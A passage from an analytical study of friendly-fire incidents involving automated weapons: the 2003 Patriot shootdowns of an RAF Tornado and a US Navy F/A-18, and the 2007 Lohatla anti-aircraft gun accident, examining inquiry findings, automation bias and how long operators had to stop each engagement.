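One of the eight contributory factors the Board found was the set of criteria Patriot used to recognise anti-radiation missiles. The system classifies a track by its flight profile and other characteristics, including whether it answers an IFF challenge. The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and ZG710 met them when it began its descent. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, describes the manoeuvre as a combat landing, in which the pilot stays high until close to the base and then dives for the runway. From the ground, this looks more like an attack than an ordinary approach does.

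The Board thought the criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The battalion could have arranged this before that night. McCarthy points out that headquarters could have passed narrower criteria to the battery by voice, and the crew could have typed them in. But narrower criteria might have excluded a missile that Iraq had acquired without anyone noticing.

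The Tornado's IFF was another factor. Coalition aircraft in Iraq could reply with an unencrypted code, Mode 1, or an encrypted one, Mode 4. Ground crew tested ZG710's Mode 4 before the engines started, and it passed. A British missile unit that regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft also logged no fault. But the Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge during the mission. It concluded that the most likely cause was a power supply failure that might not have triggered a cockpit warning. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement.

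The battery also had an IFF problem. Its Mode 4 equipment worked, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, so the crew had only one electronic way to recognise a friendly aircraft. The Board found that this made the accident more likely. A Mode 1 reply would have identified the Tornado as friendly if only its Mode 4 was faulty, but if its whole IFF set had lost power, it would not have replied in either mode.

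Two more factors concerned the planning of the flight. ZG710 followed the published speeds and heights for returning to its base, but those procedures did not account for the positions of the Patriot batteries or the arcs their missiles covered. Aircrew also had procedures for flying with a failed IFF, which the Board considered misleading, but a crew who believed their IFF was working would not have used them anyway.

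### A battery with no wider picture

The remaining three factors are the battery's isolation, its rules of engagement, and its firing doctrine and training. These are the most directly relevant to whether the crew could have stopped the engagement.

The battery was operating "autonomously" in the Army's sense, without its normal links to headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. To reach its battalion, the crew had to radio a neighbouring battery, which had voice and data links and passed messages on. The Board blamed the wrong label on the broad criteria and the missing IFF reply, and blamed the isolation for leaving the crew so little to check the label against. Some press reports conflated the two problems. FlightGlobal, for example, wrote that autonomous operation resulted in the wrong label.

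In Hawley's diagram, people apply outside information and context between the computer's classification and the decision to fire. This crew had hardly any. They lacked the identifications from other radars that a data link would have provided. According to The Cove, they also didn't know that ZG710 was one of a pair, or that the other Tornado's IFF was working. Someone with all this information might have questioned why an anti-radiation missile would be following a returning friendly jet over Kuwait. The Board thought better information would have made the crew more likely to recognise ZG710 as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

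Any order from headquarters to stop the shot would have had to pass through the neighbouring battery. McCarthy judges that this relay was too slow even for the crew to ask whether the track was a real threat. The battery could discuss only less urgent matters with its battalion, such as supplies or its next position.

The rules of engagement nevertheless allowed the battery to fire in self-defence. Caplin (2004), then a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that the rules were not robust enough to prevent a friendly aircraft without a working IFF from being classified as an anti-radiation missile. So a battery with unusually poor information was still allowed to fire at aircraft-like targets on its own judgement. Commanders could have let it keep defending the troops against ballistic missiles, its main task, while requiring confirmation from a second source before it fired at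 anything else. Under that rule, however, a real anti-radiation missile would probably have reached the radar before the confirmation arrived.

### What waiting would have done

The Ministry of Defence summary's most important finding for stopping is that, if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified ZG710 as its flight path changed. A missile aimed at a radar keeps heading towards it, whereas an aircraft that is landing has to slow down, level off and line up with a runway.

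Unlike most ways of stopping a weapon, a rule not to fire until late in the time available doesn't require anyone to suspect that something is wrong. A crew who fully believed the track's label could have followed such a rule, and the track would probably have lost its label while they waited.

This argument is limited because the Board said only "probably", and the summary does not state how long the crew would have had to wait or how much of their minute they had already used. They had plenty of time left if they fired after ten seconds, but if they fired after fifty, waiting longer would have put their radar, and perhaps their lives, at risk if the label was correct. An early shot also leaves time for another if the first misses.

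The Board found that the Army had taught its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, describes the same attitude as trusting the system "without question". He also quotes from the classified reports of the American inquiries, which criticised the training for favouring rote drills over judgement. The Army's board called Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with so little training. The Army was examining itself, which makes it harder to dismiss Hawley's criticism as an old grievance.

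Operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. According to Hawley, operator training did not cover this, and users continued to believe that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. The crew's recent experience supported that belief, because the battery had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before.

Accounts of the crew's training differ in emphasis but are compatible. Flight International (2004) called the crew newly trained. The Board described them as fully trained, but said their training covered generic threats instead of Iraqi ones and did not cover how to spot false alarms.

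In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley argues that people effectively control a system like Patriot only if they make the engagement decisions, can get an adequate picture of the situation, and have the expertise to understand it. The crew who shot down ZG710 made the engagement decision, but they had a poor picture of the situation and their training had given them little basis for questioning it.

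### Could they have aborted the missile?

Once the missile had launched, the only way left to stop it was to abort it in flight. The time the crew had to do this depends on the missile's speed and the distance it had to travel. FlightGlobal gives a range of 25 kilometres. BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006) puts the Tornado 16 miles from its airbase, which is also about 25 kilometres, so one figure may be a garbled version of the other.

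The speed has to be assumed. FlightGlobal identified the missile as a PAC-3, the newest type at the time, but early reports overstated how much the Army used it: Boese, in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, found that older PAC-2 missiles made most of the war's intercepts. For either type, take an average speed between 1,000 and 1,500 metres a second, which is roughly three to four and a half times the speed of sound. Then

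flight time = 25,000 m ÷ 1,000 m/s = 25 seconds, or 25,000 m ÷ 1,500 m/s ≈ 17 seconds

This time is calculated from an assumed speed. If the 25 kilometres was the distance at launch, the true time is a few seconds shorter, because the Tornado was flying towards the battery.

The missile's flight lasted 17 to 25 seconds, which is long enough to press a button. The operator in the first worked example, whose stop time was 8.5 seconds, could have saved the Tornado if a sign of the mistake had appeared in roughly the first 8 to 16 seconds of the flight, provided that a Patriot missile responds to an abort command that fast.

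But no such sign is known to have appeared. ZG710 did not answer the IFF challenge, and headquarters did not call. The computer might have changed the label during those seconds, but the Board's finding implies that the missile hit first. Even if the label had changed just before impact, someone would have had to notice it among up to 50 tracks.

McCarthy's list of safety requirements includes a way for operators to end an engagement after launch, but he does not count it among the requirements that people or equipment violated in this accident. The failures he identifies all happened before launch.

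### Two inquiries and an inquest

U.S. Central Command, which ran the American side of the war, announced its conclusions in May 2004. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. Investigators found no negligence, and the military did not charge or discipline anyone. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's IFF.

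The British Board agreed that the crew had followed their rules and that the IFF had failed, but it put more blame on other factors. Five of the eight factors it identified concerned the Patriot side: the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the doctrine and training, the battery's isolation and the missing Mode 1 codes. These findings don't contradict the American one, because a crew can follow every rule without negligence and still shoot down a friendly aircraft if the rules are bad enough. They suggest that disciplining the crew would have done very little to prevent another such incident.

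In October 2006 Andrew Walker, the coroner at the inquest into the deaths of Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, called them "entirely avoidable". He criticised the decision to put an autonomous battery so close to a busy flight path and found that its crew were inadequately trained.

The British changes focused on the aircraft. The RAF planned to fit all its Tornado GR4s with a new IFF system by mid-2007. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure, and a check after every take-off in which a controller would challenge the aircraft's IFF and confirm the reply. If ZG710's IFF had already failed at take-off, as the absence of any confirmed reply suggests, that check would have revealed the fault before the aircraft left Kuwait.

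## The Patriot launch against a US Navy F/A-18, April 2003, and what the Army changed

Ten days after the Tornado shootdown, a Patriot battery in Iraq fired two missiles at a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. By then commanders were having launchers kept unable to fire as a safeguard. It failed because the order to make the launchers ready to fire also triggered the launch.

### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar

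Between the two shootdowns, an American pilot disabled a Patriot battery. On 24 March 2003, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar, according to a Central Command statement carried by Fox News. The attack injured nobody. An official quoted in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003) explained that the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery.

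The soldiers who could normally have halted the battery had left their consoles to take cover, leaving it running automatically, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) adds that they were sheltering from Iraqi mortar fire. If these accounts are right, nobody was supervising the battery and only the pilot could stop it.

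It isn't clear that the pilot prevented a launch. The Los Angeles Times wrote that the radar had locked on in preparation for firing, and that he averted disaster by shooting first. But Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, which draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, reports that Patriot radars repeatedly locked on to allied aircraft. The aircrews dropped chaff, manoeuvred hard and radioed AWACS, the airborne radar planes, to get the battery to break its lock. Patriots shot down only two friendly aircraft in the war, so nearly all of these locks must have ended without a launch.

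The Air Force maintained that the F-16 pilot did not know the radar was American. Another F-16 pilot was less apologetic and said the Patriots were "now down one radar".

An anti-radiation missile is a drastic way to stop a weapon. This one removed the battery's defence against ballistic missiles and could have killed any soldiers working near the radar. Its one advantage is that it works without the crew's cooperation, whereas a call through AWACS works only if somebody in the control station answers, and this crew were in a shelter.

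### Automatic mode with the launchers in standby

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders also changed how the batteries operated. According to Hawley, units put their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. The computer kept classifying tracks and preparing engagements, but a launcher could not fire until someone returned it to ready. Hawley thinks the commanders wanted a "second look" before the system fired.

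They did not switch to semi-automatic mode, the more obvious way to get a second look, because it was too slow for ballistic missiles. The standby rule kept the computer's speed and added one step that a person had to take. It also needed no new equipment or software, so units could adopt it within days.

| Mode | Launchers | What happens when the computer labels a track a ballistic missile |
|---|---|---|
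| Semi-automatic | Ready | The system proposes a shot and fires only if an operator authorises it |
| Automatic | Ready | The system fires unless an operator halts it |
| Automatic | Standby | Nothing, until someone brings a launcher to ready; then the system fires |

In semi-automatic mode, an operator authorises a shot at one particular track. Under the standby rule, bringing a launcher to ready authorised whatever engagement the computer had already prepared. If a hostile track was on the screen, this was the last human action before launch. The operator might not have thought of it as a decision to fire, because getting ready normally comes before deciding.

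### Missiles that did not exist

Checking a target again helps only if the person checking can see the mistake, and Patriot crews had been seeing convincing false missiles for weeks. Riggs (2004) was embedded with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait before the invasion. *Blue On Blue*, his investigation for a Dallas television station, reported that the battalion's screens often showed ballistic missiles that did not exist and sometimes showed friendly aircraft as missiles. On one occasion, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, burst into the operations centre shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. They told Riggs that they had just come close to shooting down a Navy F-18.

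One officer in the battalion wrote daily reports about the false tracks, which he said went to higher command, and the battalion's commander confronted a Raytheon representative. But Raytheon's trainer could not get the system to reproduce the false tracks, so the crews could not practise telling them from real ones. A battery in Jordan had encountered false tracks earlier, but according to an internal Army briefing quoted by Riggs, nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. The U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an information paper written that September, also lists the failure to share information about such anomalies between Patriot locations.

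Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and longstanding critic of Patriot, suggested a cause in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). Batteries close together may have picked up each other's radar signals. A radar works out how far away an object is by timing the echo of its own pulse:

distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

If the receiver mistakes another battery's pulse for its own echo, the delay it measures does not give the object's distance. An error of 100 microseconds in the delay shifts the object's apparent position by 15 kilometres. A series of such errors could make an aircraft seem to move as fast as a ballistic missile, or make the radar show an object where there was none.

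Postol was inferring this from outside, but Hawley also attributes the false track of 2 April to electromagnetic interference between radars. *Machine Failing* describes the same effect when neighbouring Patriot radars tracked the same aircraft. John Pike, director of the think tank GlobalSecurity.org, told MIT Technology Review that the Army had never planned to operate so many batteries so close together.

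### 2 April 2003

Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18C Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Just after midnight, the jets were near Karbala, about 50 miles from Baghdad, where Patriot units were protecting the Army's 3rd Infantry Division. UPI (2003) reported that White's last e-mail home named avoiding American Patriots as one of his main concerns.

The Patriot crews were worried too. Intelligence briefings before the war had predicted heavy missile attacks with chemical warheads in this area, according to Riggs.

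In Hawley's account, interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command post, told the batteries, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted them to prepare to engage, not to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready. The director either did not know they were in automatic mode or forgot it as the missile seemed to approach.

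The missiles were PAC-3s, which destroy their targets by hitting them directly. A PAC-3 switches on its own radar seeker as it nears the place where the target should be. No ballistic missile was there, and the seeker locked on to White's aircraft instead. Hawley doubts that the crew knew what they had hit.

Riggs's unnamed sources gave a similar account. The screen at Echo Battery showed a highly credible ballistic missile, with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery. The battalion's command post confirmed the track, and an officer there ordered Echo to bring up its launchers, which in effect "cocked the gun". The crew could have opened a display called track amplification data, which would have shown whether the object was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. The missiles launched before anyone could check that display. The crew saw the track disappear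 and celebrated.

The second look did take place, in that people at two levels saw the track before the launch, but they saw the same wrong label. The rule would have worked better if it had required a specific check, such as reading out the object's speed, before anyone brought a launcher to ready.

Postol also faulted the missile itself. It should have searched for its target only in a limited area, he argued, but missiles in both shootdowns made large course corrections to reach aircraft on quite different paths. A tighter limit would have acted as an interlock, like the depth limits on homing torpedoes. A PAC-3 left without a target can destroy itself, as one did in an October 2012 flight test after another missile had hit the target, according to *Patriot*, a 2013 assessment by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E). But a tighter limit would probably also cause some misses,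 because a real ballistic missile may not be exactly where the radar predicts.

### Where Central Command's account differs

Central Command published a summary of its investigation in December 2004, twenty months after White's death. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) reports that one battery mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and notified the command post, which also identified it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. Each report made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

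The crews treated the second report as independent confirmation. If each battery mislabels a given aircraft one time in a thousand, and their mistakes are independent, both will mislabel it one time in a million, so their agreement is strong evidence of a missile. But if interference between their radars causes both mistakes, both batteries will tend to mislabel the same aircraft, and their agreement is little better evidence than a single report.

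The Washington Post reported that the command post then ordered the launch of two missiles. That seems to contradict Hawley's account, in which the tactical director never meant to fire. In the summary, as quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the command post "ordered the targeted battery to launch status" and two missiles were launched. This wording fits Hawley's account better, because an order to assume launch status is very close to "bring your launchers to ready". The Post may have reported it as an order to fire.

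The summary and Hawley's account still differ on two points. According to the summary, the command post "had to quickly launch a countermissile", which implies that its staff intended to shoot, whereas Hawley writes that the tactical director did not intend the launch. The summary also describes the track as a real aircraft with the wrong label, but in Hawley's account the track was false and the missile then came across the aircraft by chance. Postol's explanation could fit both descriptions of the track, since he suggested that the system linked false targets to real aircraft nearby.

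According to the summary, soldiers also violated procedures for obtaining launch status, but it doesn't specify which procedures. They might have skipped part of the second look. This will be hard to confirm because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working that night.

How to prevent a repetition depends on which account is correct. If the officer meant to fire, he needed better information about the target. If he did not, he also needed a control that clearly separated preparing to fire from firing, and a display that showed which mode the batteries were in.

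### Less than ten seconds to abort

An Army board of inquiry recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director for not terminating the engagement. The board found that he had enough evidence to do so after the missiles launched. Hawley considers this an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency to think that something was easier to foresee than it was.

Navy officials told White's father that White had radioed about seeing two missiles launch. White tried to evade them, but they hit in less than ten seconds, his father said in interviews cited by NBC News. At the speeds assumed earlier, White would have been within 10 to 15 kilometres of the launcher, and the Tornado's crew had perhaps 17 to 25 seconds between launch and impact.

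The operator in the first worked example had a stop time of 8.5 seconds, so even he would have had at most 1.5 seconds to spare. The tactical director was in a worse position because he was at the command post, not in the battery's control station. Unless he could abort the missiles from his own console, he also had to pass the order to someone in the control station.

In Hawley's account, the missiles launched when the director had not meant them to, which gave him an immediate sign that something had gone wrong. The crew that shot down the Tornado had no such sign. But the director still believed that an Iraqi missile was coming, possibly with a chemical warhead, and nobody would have minded an early shot at a real missile. To abort, he had to recognise that the target was false, and the launch gave him no information about that.

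The track amplification data would be the board's strongest evidence if it showed an aircraft's speed and somebody could have read it in time. It is therefore more reasonable to criticize the failure to look at the data before the launch than the failure to abort afterwards.

The director may never have received the reprimand. A Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. She did not know the outcome of a review of the findings that General John Abizaid, the head of Central Command, had requested. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, did not want the soldiers punished, but he objected that nobody had warned Navy and Air Force pilots about the false missile tracks.

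### Crews that held fire

Another battery, about 100 miles south of Echo, did not fire on the second F/A-18, even though its screen had changed the aircraft's label from "unknown" to "ballistic missile". Riggs was told that the crew had orders to launch, but its officers waited to examine the flight data, and the aircraft returned safely to its carrier. This crew was farther from the front than Echo's and had more time.

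The next day Echo's screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with its command post and had the authority to fire on its own, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft.

Both accounts come from unnamed sources in one television investigation. If they are accurate, they show how much it can help operators stop a weapon if they have time and distrust its labels. The officers in the south had enough time to check a label they might otherwise have accepted. Echo's officers had no new equipment or training, but they had learned overnight that the labels could be wrong. Their distrust was also risky, because if even one of the fifteen tracks had been a real missile, they would have let it through.

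### The Air Force withdraws permission to fire

After White's death the Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. After that, according to Hawley, a battery could engage only when the Air Force controlling authority specifically approved the shot. Trench Art says that commanders barred crews from putting launchers in fully automatic mode and told pilots to rely on the unencrypted IFF code. The two accounts are compatible, but the restriction Hawley describes is much larger.

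(Riggs's sources said that Echo still had authority to fire on the day after the shootdown, so the withdrawal may have taken longer than that to reach every unit.)

The restriction moved the launch decision away from people looking at the same faulty screen. It also made not launching the default if there was confusion or silence. Patriot batteries fired no more missiles in that phase of the war.

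Hawley objects that the rule took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile can arrive before a distant headquarters has received a request, considered it and replied. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to intercept, so the Air Force never had to find out whether approval would come in time. The same rule might have led to damage or casualties if it had applied two weeks earlier. Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles during the war, and none of those missiles caused either.

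Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place. Such restrictions make more sense where friendly aircraft are common and ballistic missiles are rare than during a heavy missile attack.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because at least eight of its nine engagements of Iraqi missiles had worked (Defense Science Board, 2005). But it also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

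This ratio makes even a small error rate dangerous. Suppose that Patriot wrongly labels an aircraft a ballistic missile on one sortie in 10,000. (The rate is invented.) Then

false missiles = 41,000 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 4

and, with nine real ones, almost a third of the missiles on the screens are friendly aircraft. If the enemy had fired 400 missiles, the same four errors would make up only about 1 per cent of the total. An operator who trusts the system without question would be nearly always right in that second war and dangerously wrong in the first.

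The task force considered Patriot's largely automatic operation suited to heavy missile attacks but a poor match for Iraq. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control of major system actions, and expected this to require changes to software, displays and training.

The task force found two other weaknesses. Mode 4, the encrypted IFF code, had performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot, AWACS and the Navy's Aegis air-defence system also failed to share a common picture of the sky. The task force wrote that a battery could be "very much alone", sometimes with only a weak link to its own battalion. The remedies it proposed included safe return corridors, which leave a battery with fewer friendly aircraft to classify.

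An Army lessons-learned briefing from 2003, reported by Government Executive, had gone further, urging units to operate their systems manually and avoid autonomous fire units. It also reported from earlier tests that too many IFF challenges could jam an aircraft's transponder. Challenging every aircraft more often could therefore produce fewer replies. The briefing added that Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for twelve years and had lost some of their skill at keeping track of aircraft.

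### Vigilance and trust

The Army Research Laboratory studied the people in the control stations. Major General Michael Vane's remark about 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom prompted the study. He was concerned about operators' lack of vigilance and their "absolute trust in automation". In 2004 the researchers read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train.

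By Hawley's count, American Patriot units made eleven engagements in the war, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft, a fratricide rate of 18 per cent. *Machine Failing* gives 25 per cent because it counts the F-16 incident as a twelfth engagement, although the Patriot was the target in that incident. For a crew about to fire, the 18 per cent figure is more useful than the rate of two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties, because it shows how often a decision to shoot was wrong.

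The study found that the problem began long before the crews went on duty. Designers automated what they could and left the remaining tasks to the operators, without establishing what those tasks were or whether people could do them. The Army then left the known misclassification problems out of its training, put inexperienced soldiers in key positions and let them trust the system. Hawley concluded that by the time of the war, the conditions were in place for automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output when that isn't justified.

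An operator who has never heard of a false missile track can watch one with full attention and still mistake it for a missile, so telling operators to be more vigilant would not have been enough. In the later paper, Hawley doubts that anyone can be adequately trained for supervisory control and thinks it may be unreasonable to expect people to do it reliably.

He wants crews to learn from experience when to rely on the system and when to question it, which takes difficult practice cases and years in the job. He does not conclude that the Army should abandon automation, since operators who insisted on checking everything could be overwhelmed in a large missile attack.

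The laboratory's two main recommendations were to redesign operators' roles so that soldiers, not the system, made the firing decisions, and to develop more expert crews. The Army responded to the first by testing a Fire Coordination Center, a larger team at the battalion's command post that would take over firing decisions from the two people in the battery's van. This might have helped on 2 April by giving one person time to read the speed data while another handled the launchers. But the command post had also accepted the false track that night, so a larger team also needs better information, and it has to decide within the few seconds available against a ballistic missile.

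### What later tests found

The Army changed its training. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system is not always right. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 and taught trainees to query the system about a track's classification. The Army also added oversight to the chain of people who approve a shot. But it did not make training much longer, and it kept moving soldiers to other jobs before they became proficient.

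A new software release, Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), was meant to correct many of the problems found in Iraq. When soldiers tried it in an operational test, simulated fratricides and the conditions that lead to fratricide, such as lost connections and wrongly combined tracks, were still "all-too-frequent", Hawley wrote in 2007. Army evaluators concluded that existing training did not prepare operators for the demands of the new software. These problems were mostly ignored in the request to release it.

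DOT&E reported that training was still inadequate for complex engagements in the test of the PDB-7 software, which ran from May 2012 to January 2013, as it had been in the tests of PDB-6 and PDB-6.5. Just before the PDB-7 test, the Army had transferred many of the test unit's experienced operators to units that were about to deploy. PDB-7 performed better than its predecessor against some threats and worse against others.

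DOT&E also recommended more realistic tests. It wanted Patriot crews to train alongside many types of friendly aircraft, and wanted testers to launch targets without announcing them. A test with few friendly aircraft gives a crew few chances to make the mistake that killed White, and a crew who know a target is coming have little reason to doubt the screen when it shows a missile.

In January 2017 Hawley reported that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script and crews faced something they had not trained for. These findings show that the problem outlasted at least a decade of upgrades, several of which followed direct warnings about it. Hawley gave no numbers or software versions, so his report does not show whether such incidents had become rarer. The findings also do not show how well a crew would do in 2026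 with later software.

### Was the software process to blame?

Part of the reason may be how the Pentagon buys software. *Machine Failing*, published in 2024, argues that explanations of the Patriot shootdowns pay too much attention to crews and battlefield conditions. Patriot's software followed a "waterfall" process, in which officials fixed the requirements, Raytheon designed and built the software, and soldiers tried it near the end. By the time soldiers found they could not do what the design required of them, changing it was too slow and expensive. The article traces this process back to at least 1985, when Raytheon won a contract to modernise the software.

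Hawley's experience supports much of this, since he describes the same one-way process from requirements to use. The standby rule also supports the argument, though the article does not use it. Commanders wanted a setting between letting the system fire and doing without its speed. The software had none, so they improvised one with the launcher switches, which gave an ordinary command a new and dangerous effect.

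The false tracks are harder to blame on acquisition. According to the article, interference between many radars was relatively unpredictable and would have been difficult to uncover during development. The article describes the F/A-18 shootdown as a better fit for the theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex systems with little slack will eventually fail in ways nobody foresaw. But crews in Jordan and Kuwait had seen false tracks before the invasion, and commanders could have warned every battery and pilot without changing the software.

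*Machine Failing* also argues that more experienced operators would probably not have made much difference, because they had so little time and information for overruling the system. That is plausible for Echo Battery on 2 April, but less convincing for the battery to the south, where officers with the same system and an order to launch took the time to look at the data and did not fire.

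## The anti-aircraft gun at Lohatla, October 2007

On 12 October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun at Lohatla, an army training ground in South Africa's Northern Cape, swung to the left during a live-fire exercise and fired along a row of other guns, killing nine soldiers and injuring fifteen. Anyone looking at the gun could see that it was pointing the wrong way, but the shooting was probably over in about two seconds. The Patriot crews of 2003 had some time to act, though their screens showed little reason to.

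A board of inquiry blamed the accident on a broken mechanical part. The gun had a computerised mode, but its crew were not using it. Many accounts still describe the accident as the work of a robot gun or a software fault.

### The firing line

The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, gave the fullest official account of the day in a speech to the National Assembly, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007). He described how the army had set up the exercise and what the gun did. He spoke four days after the accident, though the published text carries the accident's date. Investigators had not yet established the cause, and he asked the press not to guess at it.

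The soldiers belonged to Battery 101 of 10 Air Defence Artillery Regiment. The regiment had been at Lohatla since 10 September and had at first trained without ammunition. The battery first trained with live rounds on 12 October. Battery 102 had done the same exercise two days earlier, when each of the eight guns successfully fired between 500 and 800 rounds.

The eight guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart and all facing the same way. Lekota said the spacing was for instruction. Each was a Mark V, a twin-barrelled 35 mm gun of Swiss design made by Oerlikon, with a crew of four and magazines that held 137 rounds each. The crews were to shoot at ground targets 1,500 to 2,000 metres away. An experienced captain was the safety officer.

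Firing began at 7 a.m., and the gun at the far right of the row had a stoppage. Technicians repaired it while the other guns kept firing, which Lekota described as a normal drill. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung completely to the left, so that it pointed down the whole 140-metre row, and one barrel fired a burst of 15 to 20 shots. The burst hit the nearest gun first, and killed or injured members of every crew to the left.

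Seven crews of four make 28 people, so if all 24 casualties were gunners, the burst hit all but four of them. The shells were explosive, so one could hit several people, and Mail & Guardian's *Investigation into military accident under way* (2007) mentions two soldiers in hospital with shrapnel wounds. Even so, most of the burst must have gone along the row, because a gun that kept turning while it fired so few shots would have put most of them into empty ground.

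### Manual and electric firing

The Mark V has two firing modes. In electric mode the barrels are free to move, and a computer keeps them within safety boundaries that somebody has set in advance. In manual mode the crew sight the gun on the target and then clamp the barrels in position. All eight guns at Lohatla were in manual mode. (This differs from the manual mode of Phalanx, which still tracks targets by itself.)

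The software boundaries did not apply on 12 October because they work only in electric mode. In manual mode, the clamp keeps the barrel within its safe arc by holding it still. This was a sensible arrangement for soldiers firing live rounds for the first time, at stationary targets. But if the gun came free, no software limit would stop it from turning.

Lekota's speech does not explain how a clamped gun could swing. The clamp might have slipped or broken, or perhaps the technicians released it to make their repair and nobody fastened it again. The board of inquiry later found a break in a different part of the mechanism, but press reports of its findings do not mention the clamp.

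### How long the burst lasted

The published accounts disagree about how many shells the gun fired and how quickly. The text of Lekota's speech gives 15 to 20 shots "in under a second". The news agency Sapa's report of the same speech, published in the Mail & Guardian as *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007), gives the same number of shots but in one-eighth of a second. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008), an article on the technology news site ITWeb, gives eight shells in two seconds. The first newspaper report, *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007), describes the gun firing hundreds of shells until its two 250-round magazines were empty.

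The gun's rate of fire provides a check. Each barrel has a rated rate of 550 rounds a minute, or about 9.2 a second. For one barrel,

time for 15 shots = 15 ÷ 9.2 ≈ 1.6 seconds

time for 20 shots = 20 ÷ 9.2 ≈ 2.2 seconds

shots in one-eighth of a second = 9.2 ÷ 8 ≈ 1

| Account | Shots | Time given | Time needed at the rated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lekota, published text | 15 to 20, from one barrel | Under a second | 1.6 to 2.2 seconds |
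| Mail & Guardian, report of the speech | 15 to 20, from one barrel | One-eighth of a second | 1.6 to 2.2 seconds |
| Engelbrecht | 8 | Two seconds | 0.9 seconds from one barrel |
| Hosken and colleagues | Hundreds, from two 250-round magazines | None | 27 seconds with both barrels firing |

None of the three accounts that give a time, as it stands, matches the gun's rated rate of fire. An eighth of a second is impossible because one barrel would have to fire at least 7,200 rounds a minute, thirteen times its rating, to fire 15 to 20 shots. "Under a second" is also too short for one barrel. It roughly fits both barrels firing together, which would take 0.8 to 1.1 seconds, but Lekota said explicitly that only one fired.

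The figures make more sense if somebody mixed them up. One barrel would fire almost exactly fifteen to twenty shots in two seconds, and eight shots would take just under a second. The "eight" in one account and the "eighth" in another may be a single figure that somebody misheard. Alternatively, the eighth of a second could originally have been the time a shell would take to travel the length of the row. A 35 mm shell leaves the barrel at about 1,175 metres a second and would cover the row's 140 metres in 0.12 seconds. These are guesses, but each requires only one mistake by a speaker or reporter, whereas the published figures can be right only if the gun fired much faster or slower than it was built to.

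The report that the gun fired hundreds of shells is the easiest to reject. It came out the day after the accident, when little was known, and it gets other details wrong. It lists five guns instead of eight and gives a magazine size almost twice Lekota's figure. With 137 rounds in each magazine, the gun could have fired at most 274 rounds, over about 15 seconds.

The burst most probably lasted about two seconds, and perhaps only one. The number of shots is less certain than the official figure suggests, because nobody published a recording or a count of spent cartridges. But in every account except the first newspaper report, the people on the row had two seconds or less to react.

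They may have had slightly longer than that to react, because the first sign of trouble was the gun's swing. Nobody reported how long the swing took. If it took one second and the gun did not fire until it had finished turning, about three seconds passed between the first sign and the last shot. The drilled operator in the first worked example, with a stop time of 4.5 seconds, would have been about 1.5 seconds too late.

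Lekota did not explain why the burst ended. The magazine could hold 137 rounds, so it was probably not empty. Perhaps the gun jammed again, or the gunner let go of the trigger. If the gunner let go, they stopped the gun about as fast as anyone can, and nine people still died.

### The officer who tried to stop the gun

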